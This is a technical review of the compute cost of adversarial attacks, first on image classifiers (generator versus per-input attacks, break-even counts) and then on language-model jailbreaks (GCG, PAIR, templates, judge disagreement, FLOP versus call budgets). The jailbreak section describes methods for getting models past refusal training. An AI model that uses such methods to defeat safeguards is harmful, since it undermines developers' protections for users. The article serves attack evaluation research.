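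The training-time comparison with C-GSP depends on how the target classes arrive. Sun and colleagues assume they come in five groups of 200, so C-GSP and ESMA must retrain for each group, while GAKer trains only on the first and treats the other four as new targets. Training on the first 200 classes alone takes 74 hours for C-GSP and 132 for GAKer. GAKer saves time only on the other 800 classes, where its success rate is much lower.

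The estimate for C-GSP may also be too low, because it assumes 200 classes per network and Yang and colleagues used 50. If each of their 20 networks took the same 74 hours, the total would be 1,480 hours, four times the figure in the table.

It is unclear what TTP's 13.1 hours cover. The table lists one epoch of 13.1 hours per class, but Naseer and colleagues trained for 20 epochs. With their 50,000 images, a 13.1-hour epoch would mean processing about one image per second, which seems far too slow for this card. The figure may cover all 20 epochs, or one epoch through a much larger set of images. If it covers only one of 20 similar epochs, the total is 20 times as long.

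### Tuning and failed runs

The hours above cover only the final trainings. To choose the settings for GAKer, Sun and colleagues tried five values of α and five numbers of images per class. One combination belongs to both series, so that makes nine trainings. If each took the 132 hours they list for the method, the search took nearly 1,200 hours. Some of these runs may have been shorter, but the estimate also leaves out their tests of how many classes to train on and how to choose them.

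An attack's upfront work also includes the designs that failed. Yang and colleagues first based C-GSP on BigGAN, an image-generating network, but it performed very badly even on the source model. Training their final design on random noise instead of real images also failed.

Iterated attacks need tuning as well, but each trial usually takes much less time. The 300-step attack that Zhao, Liu and Larson timed took about three seconds per image, so trying one setting on 1,000 images would take 50 minutes. Trying one setting of a generator can require retraining it.

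An attacker who copies published settings avoids most of the search for good ones, but may have to repeat part of it for a different source model or dataset because the best settings might not carry over.

### Per-input attacks that train something first

An attack that optimises each image separately can still need a lot of work before its first input. Naseer and colleagues point out that two such attacks by Inkawhich and others, both feature-based, first need a labelled dataset to train an extra classifier for every target class. The attacker must also find out which layer or combination of layers in the source model works best. As with TTP's generators, the training required grows with the number of classes.

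Other methods change the source model before the attack begins. DRA fine-tunes it. Model Alignment fine-tunes it so that its outputs agree more closely with another model's, and LGV continues its training and saves several versions along the way. All of these add to *R*, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each source model.

The usual categories don't reliably show whether an attack needs training before its first input. Wang and colleagues define generation-based attacks as those that train a generator, so the definition includes the training. They define model-related attacks as those that modify how information passes forward or backward through the source model, which doesn't suggest any training. Yet this group includes DRA, which fine-tunes the source model, alongside attacks that leave its parameters unchanged. Neither DRA's step count nor its success rate shows this fine-tuning.

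An adversarially trained source model can require much more compute still. Ordinary training uses one forward and one backward pass per image in each epoch. If the developer first attacks each image with ten steps, the total rises to eleven passes in each direction. Such a source can make a plain attack transfer much better, but only after this extra training.

An attacker who can query the victim may also need to do so before attacking the first input. Kurakin and colleagues describe attackers who send inputs to the victim and train a substitute model on its answers. They say that searching directly through queries usually takes much longer per image but avoids the initial work of building a substitute, so it may be better when the attacker needs only a few adversarial examples.

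### A competition that limited only running time

The NIPS 2017 competition, which Google Brain organised, was an early large test of attacks under common rules. Kurakin and colleagues describe separate tracks for targeted attacks, which have the harder goal, and untargeted attacks, with 65 and 91 submissions in the final round, and a third track for defences. Attackers submitted programs without knowing which defences they would face, and the organisers ran them on 5,000 secret images.

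Each program had at most 500 seconds for a batch of 100 images, or five seconds per image. A program that ran out of time scored nothing for the images it had not finished. The organisers set this limit to control their own computing budget. The rules in their report did not limit computation before submission, except that entrants had only from the competition's opening in early July 2017 until the final deadline on 1 October.

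TSAIL, the team that won both attack tracks, used the momentum attack on several models at once. Its untargeted version took ten steps on eight models, or 80 gradients per image, with a median time of 423 seconds per batch. Its targeted version took either 40 steps on two models or 20 steps on five, depending on the perturbation budget, with a median of 392 seconds. At these speeds, 300 steps on even one model would probably have broken the time limit, so the limit excluded the long searches that were later found to help targeted attacks so much.

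The limit also favoured entrants who could do their work beforehand. The team iwiwi trained a generator against eight classifiers and came fourth in the untargeted track, with a score of 0.769 against the winner's 0.782. Its median time was 76 seconds per batch, less than a fifth of the winner's. The team says it used a much larger network and more computing power than earlier work on such generators, but the training did not count against the time limit.

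This generator also had to handle a perturbation budget that the organisers varied from batch to batch. An iterated attack can use whatever budget it is given, but a generator usually learns to work with only one. The team therefore trained its network to produce 13 perturbations at once, one for each budget the team expected. It also gave the network the gradient from one of the classifiers as an additional input, so each image still needed a forward and a backward pass through that classifier.

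The competition did not count tuning either. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, chose the step sizes and the models to attack at each step by trial and error on the 1,000 practice images the organisers had released.

Counting only running time made sense for the organisers, since that was the part they paid for. The ranking might differ for an attacker who also had to pay for training. The competition shows that a generator could nearly match the best iterated attacks in much less time per image, but it doesn't show how much computation the whole attack took.

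### Which inherited costs should count?

Almost every attack discussed so far begins with a classifier that someone else trained. The competition's organisers chose a task for which many classifiers already existed, so that entrants could concentrate on the attacks. Papers on transfer attacks don't count the work of training a downloaded ResNet-50, or of labelling the more than a million images it was trained on.

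One view is that only what the attacker must add to what is already available should count. This is right for predicting what someone would do against an ordinary photo classifier, because they can download a suitable source model. It also suits a tester who already has the models and wants to know which attack to run next.

Anyone who counts no training for a published ResNet-50 has to treat a published generator the same way, provided that it fits the attacker's target class and budget. For example, if a trained TTP generator for the class "fire truck" is publicly available, an attacker who wants that class doesn't need to train one. The amount of training an attack needs therefore depends on what is available at the time and can fall to zero without any change in the method.

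The other view counts everything a new attacker would need. This is more appropriate when the attacker has little to reuse, for example with a classifier of medical scans whose training data is private and for which no similar model is public. Training a source model may then take more resources than any other part of the attack, and an attack that needs four source models requires far more than an attack that needs only one.

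When two attacks use the same inherited model, counting its training time doesn't change which attack needs less preparation, but it does shrink the ratio between them. Suppose one attack adds 10 hours of preparation and another adds 130, and both start from a classifier that took 1,000 hours to train. The second needs 13 times as much added preparation, but only about 12% more in total. The difference is 120 hours either way, so it is safer to compare than the ratio.

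Counting everything that went into an attack has no natural stopping point, since the classifier's developers also had failed runs and built on earlier work. A workable rule is to count whatever the attacker could not download, plus any inherited item that one attack needs and the other doesn't. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 then doesn't count for someone attacking a photo classifier, who can download one, but both the adversarial training and the data count for someone attacking the medical classifier.

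## When is an attack trained in advance cheaper than one optimised for each input?

An attack that needs long training but little work per input can take less total time than one optimised for each input, if the attacker has enough inputs. The number needed depends on the training time, the time the other attack takes per input, and the number of target classes.

### The break-even number

With one source model, the total cost of attacking *n* inputs towards *K* target classes is

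$$C = F + K\,G + n\,c$$

*F* is the cost of preparation that the attacker does once, whatever the target classes, such as tuning the settings. *G* is the cost of preparation for each target class, previously part of *F*, and *c* is the cost per input. An image attacked with ten target classes counts as ten inputs, because each class needs its own perturbation.

Training TTP's one-class generators counts towards *G*, and training GAKer's single network counts towards *F*. An ordinary iterated attack has *G* = 0, and nearly all its computation counts towards *c*.

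Let subscript 1 stand for the generator and 2 for the per-input attack. They cost the same when

$$F_1 + K G_1 + n c_1 = F_2 + K G_2 + n c_2$$

and solving for *n* gives the break-even number:

$$n^* = \frac{(F_1 - F_2) + K\,(G_1 - G_2)}{c_2 - c_1}$$

The numerator is the generator's extra preparation, and the denominator is what it saves on each input. If the extra preparation is all per-class training, *n\** grows in proportion to *K*, so the generator needs a fixed number of inputs per class to make up for that training. If the extra preparation is all in *F*, *n\** stays the same however many classes the attacker wants.

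### Ten hours against forty minutes

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, report times for both kinds of attack on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The attack trained in advance is M3D, a generator that improves on TTP and, like TTP, needs a separate network for each target class. With ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 16/255 and "street sign" as the target class, M3D took 10 hours of training on 50,000 images to reach a targeted success rate of about 60%. An iterated attack that randomly rescales the image before computing each gradient reached a similar rate in 40 minutes.

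The 40 minutes is useful only if we know how many images it covers. Liu and colleagues don't give the number beside that figure, but their other results make it fairly clear. Their full attack, S4ST, also changes colours and rescales separate blocks of the image. It took 24.4 minutes for 1,000 images in the same street-sign comparison, or 1.46 seconds each, and they separately list 1.45 seconds per image for it. The 40 minutes therefore almost certainly covers 1,000 images too, which makes 2.4 seconds per image. Ignoring the time M3D needs to process an image after training,

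$$n^* = \frac{36{,}000 \text{ seconds}}{2.4 \text{ seconds}} = 15{,}000$$

The time M3D takes to attack each image raises the break-even point only a little. Training M3D and attacking 1,000 images took 606.1 minutes in total. If training took exactly 600 minutes, each image took 0.37 seconds, and break-even rises to about 17,700 images. But the 10-hour training time is probably rounded. At the 15 milliseconds per image that Yang and colleagues report for their generator, break-even is about 15,100 images.

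The number of images M3D needs to catch up depends more on which attack it is compared with. M3D would need about 24,600 images to catch up with S4ST, which is faster than the simple rescaling attack because that attack enlarges the images and so needs more computation. It would need only about 6,400 to catch up with H-Aug, an older attack that took 5.64 seconds per image in another of Liu and colleagues' tests.

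S4ST also required preparation. Liu and colleagues spent 2 hours and 15 minutes searching for its settings, and including this time lowers the break-even number from 24,600 to about 19,100. The lower number is too favourable to M3D because it leaves out any time its developers spent on tuning. The same S4ST search also works for every target class, so with ten classes it lowers the break-even number by only about 2%.

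### More target classes

Each new class adds 10 hours to M3D's training, while the iterated attack needs no extra preparation. The table gives the number of inputs at which training in advance breaks even with the 2.4-second attack. For GAKer, it uses the training time of 132 hours that Sun and colleagues estimated on the same model of card.

| Target classes | M3D training | M3D break-even | GAKer training | GAKer break-even |
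|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 15,000 inputs | 132 hours | 198,000 inputs |
| 10 | 100 hours | 150,000 inputs | 132 hours | 198,000 inputs |
| 100 | 1,000 hours | 1.5 million inputs | 132 hours | 198,000 inputs |
| 1,000 | 10,000 hours | 15 million inputs | 132 hours | 198,000 inputs |

For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, M3D takes less total computation than optimising each input separately only when it attacks more than ten times as many inputs as there are images in ImageNet's training set. GAKer reaches that point with far fewer inputs, but it rarely succeeds on the 800 classes it did not see in training.

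### Why the tests use ten classes

The usual test dataset has 1,000 images, each with its own target label, so a full test of TTP would need up to 1,000 generators for each source model. In their paper on Everywhere, Zeng and colleagues use four source models, count 4 × 1,000 generators, and call the training computationally prohibitive. Training 4,000 generators would take one graphics card about six years at the 13.1 hours per class that Sun and colleagues list for TTP. An iterated attack at 2.4 seconds per image would finish the same test on all four models in under three hours.

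Zeng et al. and Liu et al. instead follow a ten-class protocol from Naseer et al. The target classes are grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. Each image is used with all ten targets.

This makes generators testable, but it hides their main disadvantage, the extra training needed to add classes. Neither team had to train TTP for the ten classes they used, because its developers had already released those generators. Success rates alone don't show that an eleventh class might take another 10 hours or more.

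Even with ten classes, which attack takes less time depends on the number of images. With 1,000 images per class, an iterated attack at 2.4 seconds per input takes 6.7 hours for all 10,000 inputs, while training M3D takes 100 hours. Naseer and colleagues used 49,950 validation images for each class. At that scale, the iterated attack would take 333 hours, and M3D would be faster.

The choice of target classes also affects success rates. Zeng and colleagues tested six per-input attacks with random targets, with the least likely class for each image, and with the ten classes, using ResNet-50 as the source model and the same four victim models in every case. All six attacks had their highest success rates on the ten classes, 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points above their rates on random targets. The strongest combination, Everywhere added to CFM, succeeded 75.5% of the time on the ten classes, 69.8%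 on random targets and 59.1% on the least likely classes.

Liu and colleagues' results are less uniform. S4ST did better on the ten classes than on the dataset's own targets against 14 of 15 victims, but ODI, which projects the image onto 3D objects, did worse on the ten classes against eight of the 15. The ten classes may be slightly easier than average, but the effect differs between attacks, so no single correction fits them all. Naseer and colleagues also define a test with 100 classes, each from a different group. It would represent ImageNet better, but training M3D for it would take about 1,000 hours.

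C-GSP, a generator that uses one network for several classes, probably benefits more from the small selection of classes. Zeng and colleagues trained it on only the ten test classes, whereas Yang and colleagues trained each network on 50 to cover all of ImageNet. C-GSP succeeds less often as one network covers more classes, so its ten-class result probably overstates how well it would do on all 1,000.

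### Which attacks succeed more often?

The Everywhere paper compares the two kinds of attack with ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The iterated attacks all include Everywhere and run for 200 steps. These are targeted success rates averaged over the ten classes:

| Attack | Average | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM + Everywhere | 75.5% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
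| TTP | 59.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| SupHigh + Everywhere | 57.9% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 19.0% | 39.4% |
| Logit + Everywhere | 53.9% | 83.1% | 74.0% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| C-GSP | 47.3% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 30.1% | 34.4% |
| Cross-entropy + Everywhere | 40.2% | 63.3% | 58.8% | 15.1% | 23.6% |

SupHigh also lowers the scores of competing labels. Two more iterated attacks, not shown, average about 55%, so TTP beats five of the six iterated attacks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that iterated attacks can match or beat generators, which is true of the best iterated attack, but they acknowledge that a trained generator is much faster per image.

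In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, the same four researchers (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) ran a second comparison with a smaller budget. The paper proposes AaF, which fine-tunes a finished adversarial example for a few steps and averages its successive versions. The source model is again ResNet-50, and the results are averaged over Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

| Attack | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | Share of success kept |
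|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 64.9% | 29.5% | 45% |
| SupHigh + AaF | 60.9% | 33.0% | 54% |
| Logit + AaF | 59.1% | 30.6% | 52% |
| C-GSP | 51.5% | 6.3% | 12% |

TTP leads at the larger budget and falls slightly behind at the smaller one. Zeng and colleagues explain that generators rely on drawing patterns that resemble the target class, which is harder when each pixel can change less. But most of the difference between how much success generators and iterated attacks keep at the smaller budget comes from C-GSP. TTP keeps only slightly less than the iterated attacks do, and on Inception-v3 it still leads at ε = 8, with 5.7% against at most 3.9%.

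Training may explain part of the fall. Zeng and colleagues describe only one set of TTP generators and one C-GSP network for both budgets. If those networks were trained at a budget of 16, testing them at 8 put them at a disadvantage that an iterated attack doesn't have. Retraining them for the smaller budget might help, but the attacker would then incur *G* twice.

These two comparisons are not independent evidence about generators. TTP and C-GSP have exactly the same scores in both papers on the three victims they share, so the papers probably use the same set of results. The released TTP generators were also clearly not the strongest available. When Liu and colleagues tested 15 victims at 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the source, M3D averaged 63.8% and TTP 39.1%. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), dividing the logits by five in the training loss raised a generator's average over the ten classes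 to 91.98%, without any images of the target class, although that test used many more images, so its figure isn't directly comparable.

In Liu and colleagues' test, S4ST averaged 77.7%, ahead of M3D, and CFM without Everywhere averaged 71.5%. The iterated attacks ran for 900 steps in this test, which may be why CFM reached 81.7% on Inception-v3, compared with the 59.0% it reached with Everywhere in 200 steps.

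In all three comparisons, the experimenters had developed one of the per-input attacks, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune a downloaded generator, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. Liu and colleagues took the sound precaution of tuning S4ST without using the victim models, but they did use 50 images from the dataset they later tested it on.

### Cost per success

The 15,000-image break-even compares two attacks with similar success rates. When the rates differ, a better measure is the cost per success. If *p* is the success rate, it is

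$$\frac{C}{n\,p} = \frac{F + K G}{n\,p} + \frac{c}{p}$$

The first term shrinks as the attacker processes more inputs, and the second stays the same. In the street-sign comparison, M3D succeeded on 61.9% of inputs and S4ST on 81.9%. Ignoring M3D's running time and S4ST's tuning, the costs are:

| Inputs | M3D, seconds per success | S4ST, seconds per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.2 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
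| 32,500 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

S4ST's higher success rate moves break-even from about 24,600 inputs to about 32,500.

Measuring time per success also helps identify attacks that are quick but ineffective. The fastest iterated attack in Liu and colleagues' tests took 1.24 seconds per image but reached the target class on only 0.8% of attempts, so it took 155 seconds per success. H-Aug took more than four times as long per image, but only 8.2 seconds per success.

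A per-input attack can often raise its success rate by using more computation on each image. When Liu and colleagues averaged S4ST's gradients over ten altered copies per step, its success over 14 victims rose from 83.0% to about 89.8%. If the time per image also grew tenfold, each image would take 14.5 seconds, and M3D would take less total time after only about 2,500 images.

The measure counts every success equally, which suits an attacker with an unlimited supply of images. But an attacker who must fool the victim on 80% of a fixed set of images can't use an attack that succeeds on 62%, however efficient it is per success.

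### Trying again after a failure

It is tempting to assume that a cheap attack with a low success rate can simply run again on the images where it failed. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, 50 attempts would succeed on about 64% of images. But the chance usually varies from image to image. With $p_i$ as the chance for image *i*, the share of *N* images that succeed at least once in *r* attempts is

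$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[1 - (1-p_i)^r\right]$$

If one image in 30 has a 60% chance of success per attempt and the others have none, the average chance is still 2%. But 50 attempts per image succeed on only about 3.3% of images, because most of the extra attempts go to images on which the attack can't succeed.

Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an experiment in which the expected rate of targeted transfer averaged 0.02 over the starting inputs and never exceeded 0.6. This result doesn't support treating every input as equally easy.

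Repeating a generator attack on the same image usually achieves nothing, since the network gives the same output each time. An iterated attack with random transformations produces a different example each time, but it still uses the same image and source model, so it may well fail again for the same reason. Changing the source model is more promising. The attacker also needs some response from the victim to know which images to retry.

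### Which uses favour which attack?

A generator suits someone who needs many adversarial examples for a few target classes, such as a tester who wants a model to classify every image in a validation set as "street sign". It is also the natural choice when a suitable trained generator can already be downloaded.

A tight time limit can favour a generator even when it takes more computation in total. Video at 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds per frame. A generator that takes 15 milliseconds can keep up, but an iterated attack that takes 2.4 seconds can't. More graphics cards would let the attacker process more frames at once, but each attacked frame would still be ready too late. The wait may be longer than 2.4 seconds, since Liu and colleagues timed their attacks in batches of ten images.

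Per-input attacks are better when the victims keep changing and the attacker wants to change the source model to match. M3D has to attack 15,000 inputs per class to make up for the time spent training it on each source, so an attacker who retrains it after every 5,000 never recovers that time. A per-input attack only needs another downloaded model. When S4ST used ViT as its source instead of ResNet-50, its average success rate on other transformers rose from 75.6% to 81.6% without new tuning, assuming that Liu and colleagues left ViT out of the second average. The time per image rose from 1.45 to 4.05 seconds.

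A per-input attack is an even clearer choice when the attacker wants to alter a single valuable image. Training M3D for that image's target class would take 10 hours. In a small part of that time, the attacker could run a per-input attack with more steps, more altered copies of the image and several source models.

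## How are goals and costs compared for attacks on language models?

An attack on a language model, often called a jailbreak, tries to get help that the model's developers trained it to refuse. A written answer has no class label to check, so a judge has to decide whether the attack worked. The judge may be another language model, a trained classifier, a list of refusal phrases or a person. Costs are also harder to compare than for image attacks, because the main classes of attack do different kinds of work for each request:

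| Class of attack | Work for each request |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | A few victim calls, at most one per template |
| Repeated random sampling | Victim calls for as long as the attacker likes |
| Search run by an attacker model | Victim calls, plus calls to a second language model |
| Gradient search | Many forward and backward passes through a model whose parameters the attacker has |

An attacker can use gradient search against a closed commercial model only by transfer from another model.

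### What replaces the targeted and untargeted goals?

A targeted attack on an image classifier succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label except the true one. The goal of a jailbreak lies between these, because the attacker chooses the request beforehand but more answers would fulfil it than anyone could list.

A gradient search can't easily optimize for a set of answers that hasn't been listed, so it uses a simpler target. GCG, one of the attacks whose costs Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare in *Risk Under Pressure*, searches at each step for a change that makes the answer more likely to begin with a fixed phrase. But the paper counts an attack as a success only when a judge model classifies the answer as unsafe, however it begins. The search therefore has something like a targeted goal, while the success rate measures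 a looser one.

An answer can meet either goal without meeting the other. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested commercial models for the organisation FAR.AI. They told human raters to reject answers that open with agreement but contain nothing harmful, and to accept answers that open with a refusal but then give the harmful content.

When an attacker model rewrites the request, the goal can also change. In one example that Ehghaghi and colleagues present as a success, the original request was for help pirating files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the victim was answering a question about sharing open-source software, and its answer advised against downloading copyrighted material. The judge model still classified the answer as unsafe. It received the rewritten request but not the original, so it couldn't compare the answer with the original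 goal.

This drift probably inflates success rates more for attacker-model search than for fixed templates, which keep the original request. Timm and colleagues' raters reject answers to a different question. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) give their judge the original request in *Fair ASR*, a comparison of 11 attacks.

### How far does the judge move the rate?

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated judges to identical answers from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. On Llama-3's 520 answers to GCG, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was weaker:

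| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 answers that the human annotator had labelled as successes, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which scores only the answer, wrongly flagged 32 Llama-3 refusals, about 6% of the model's answers. Many of these refusals mentioned bombs or weapons. Such false positives set a floor on the measured success rate, much as images misclassified without any attack do for untargeted attacks. The human labels show little difference between the two models.

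All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 GCG answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator had labelled as successes.

Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on which scores the experimenter counts as successes. When one judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

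Wan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to judges giving different weight to whether the model did what the request asked and whether its answer could cause harm. A model that responds to a request for fake news with an absurd joke has arguably complied, but the joke wouldn't deceive anyone. In their own labels, Wan and colleagues count a fake news answer only if it could plausibly cause harm, but they count any answer about weapons or hacking that gives steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. One annotator assigned the labels, so they are a reference point, not ground truth.

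Large differences between attacks remain when the judge changes. All eight judges scored an attack that modifies the victim model itself far above GCG, although the gap varied from 58 to 91 percentage points. Smaller differences are much less reliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

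Using the same judge for every attack helps, but it doesn't equalise effort. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them all on ten victims with GPT-4o as the only judge. The original evaluations had used several judge models, and three had used human raters. The best kind of search depended on the victim. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample several candidates averaged 50.9%, against 26.8% for attacks that learn from the victim's answers. On GPT-4, the averages were 45.0% and 71.5% respectively.

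But each attack kept its own default settings, so some probably had more attempts than others. Retries can affect success rates a good deal. The rebuilt version of the SATA-MLM attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% in its original paper, and Fang and colleagues credit part of the gain to stronger retries.

### Adding up the work in FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring all of an attack's work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The count doesn't depend on the graphics card or the batch size, which make running times so hard to compare. They estimate the cost of a forward pass as

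$$C_{fwd} \approx 2NL$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *L* the number of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. The three attacks they compare then cost, for each step,

$$c_{template} = 2N_V L_V + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{search} = c_{template} + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{gradient} = c_{template} + (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_V L_{opt}$$

The subscripts *V*, *J* and *A* stand for the victim, the judge and the attacker model. Every attack requires one victim answer and one judgment per step, and attacker-model search also requires a rewrite. Gradient search also requires 128 forward passes to test candidate changes, plus the equivalent of three more to compute the gradient. The three comes from counting a backward pass as two forward passes and adding 50% for overhead. $L_{opt}$ is the length of the text in these passes.

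The risk-compute curve shows how success grows with this cost. If request *i* first succeeds at step $s_i$, then after a limit of λ steps the two coordinates are

$$R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \le \lambda], \qquad \bar{C}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\, s_i)} c_t$$

*R* is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and $\bar{C}$ is the average cost per request so far. Suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs (a TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs), and an attack on four requests succeeds on the first at step 1, the second at step 2 and the third at step 5, but never succeeds on the fourth. With a limit of two steps, the success rate is 50% and the average cost is (10 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4, or 17.5 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks and models by the cost at which an attack first reaches a 50% success rate.

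One of their victims is Tulu3-DPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on preference data, which marks one answer as better than another. On the 200 requests of the HarmBench dataset, they report:

| Attack | Class | TFLOPs to reach 50% | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search | 521.2 | 52% |
| PAIR | Attacker-model search | 79.9 | 75% |
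| JailBroken | Fixed templates | 40.9 | 67% |

PAIR has the highest success rate after ten steps, but the templates reach a 50% success rate at about half PAIR's cost and less than a twelfth of GCG's.

Ten steps may be too few for GCG. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that targeted attacks on images kept improving for hundreds of steps, and GCG has a similar goal, which is to make the model produce a fixed phrase. GCG's success rate on Tulu3-DPO had only just passed 50% when the test ended.

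Measuring attacks in FLOPs may also make large victims look more robust than they are. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion), the compute GCG needs to reach 50% success rises from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are genuinely more resistant to GCG. Its success after ten steps does fall from 99% to 73%, which is some evidence for this. But each pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as much compute, so the total would rise steeply even if the attack needed the same number of steps. The templates' compute rises only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, partly because much of it goes to the judge, which stays the same size.

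### Do the reported totals add up?

Some of the compute totals are too low for the input lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report. Their judge has 8 billion parameters and an average input of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, so one judgment should take 29 to 35 TFLOPs. Yet the total for the templates to reach 50% on the smallest Qwen model is 8.2 TFLOPs, which includes at least one judgment per request.

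The figures for gradient search have a similar problem. At 80 tokens, the shortest average length reported, one gradient step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take at least 168 TFLOPs. But the reported compute for reaching 50% on Tulu3-Base, the version before this later training, is 59.3 TFLOPs, which is less than a single step should take.

Both discrepancies would largely disappear if the true lengths were about a quarter of those stated. The stated lengths may be in characters, since English text averages roughly four characters per token. This is a guess, and Ehghaghi and colleagues say they used exact token counts. But they also cut the judge's input to 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the answer, which makes 2,000 tokens hard to reach. The absolute totals are less reliable than the order of the three attacks, which is probably correct because a gradient step takes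 several times as much compute as a template step with either set of lengths.

If the figure of 8.2 TFLOPs for breaking the smallest Qwen model is right, almost all of that compute goes to the judge, which checks the victim's answers. By the same formula, the victim uses at most about 0.3 TFLOPs to produce its answer. An attacker might instead check the answers by reading them.

The paper also contradicts itself about the source model in its transfer test, in which GCG examples built on one model succeed on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. The source is Tulu3-8B-DPO in the description of the experiment but Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results. The difference matters because a gradient step takes about 16 times as much compute on the first model as on the second. The reported efficiency suggests that the source was Qwen2.5-0.5B. A gain of 0.0049 in success rate per TFLOP and a final rate of 15% imply a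 total of about 31 TFLOPs per request, while gradient search on Tulu3-8B-DPO takes hundreds.

### Counting calls to the victim

He and colleagues use a different unit in their protocol, Fair-ASR. They give every attack the same maximum number of calls to the victim model per request and report the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that limit. Refusals, blocked answers and each answer in a batch all count as calls. They record calls to the attacker model separately.

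The limit can reverse a ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker-model search named TAP succeeds on 60.5% of requests within five victim calls, and repeated random sampling on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, repeated sampling leads by 96.0% to 91.5%. The first gap is 34 requests out of 200 and the second only nine, so the early lead is more secure than the later one. But the averages over five victims on another dataset, JailbreakBench, show the same reversal:

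| Victim calls allowed | TAP | Repeated sampling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

Judge errors can favour an attack that makes many calls, because He and colleagues stop at the first answer the judge accepts. Their judge is Llama Guard 4, whose predecessor, Llama Guard 3, wrongly accepted 20 of 992 failed answers, or about 2%, in a test by Wan and colleagues. If a judge made errors at that rate, independently on each call, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 10% of requests after five calls and on 87% after 100.

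The real effect must be much smaller for some victims. The AutoDAN attack scored only 11% on gpt-oss-120b with up to 100 calls per request, so at most 11% of requests could be false successes. Errors probably cluster on particular requests and on answers that are not plain refusals. Still, repeated sampling used an average of 27.4 calls per request on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16.2 for TAP, so the judge had more chances to wrongly count a repeated-sampling attempt as a success.

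The separate count of attacker calls shows what some attacks spend in order to save victim calls. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench:

| Attack | Victim-call limit for 60% success | Average attacker calls | Victim-call limit for 90% success | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
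| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

ReNeLLM needs the fewest calls to the victim model, but it calls the attacker model more than 17 times before it first calls the victim. A third model screens its rewrites and sends unsuitable ones back. In both counts, He and colleagues leave out this screening, so an attack can still appear to need fewer calls if it moves work to a model whose calls aren't counted.

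### One total or separate counts?

Counting FLOPs captures differences in computation that counting calls misses. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that a fixed query limit treats a template and a gradient step as the same effort, although one can take orders of magnitude more computation than the other. A limit on victim calls can also miss most of the computation in a transfer attack, which may work mainly on the source model and then call the victim once.

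He and colleagues reply that nobody outside the company can know how many FLOPs a closed model uses, whereas anyone can count calls. They also argue that a FLOP used by the victim is not equivalent to one used on the attacker's own hardware. Commercial services limit the rate of calls and may suspend an account after repeated abuse, while an attacker can run a private model all night without that risk.

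The two sides have different situations in mind. FLOPs are a good measure of cost for someone testing an open model on their own hardware, who pays for all the computation and has no account to lose. A commercial service charges by the token instead, and people who attack it risk losing access.

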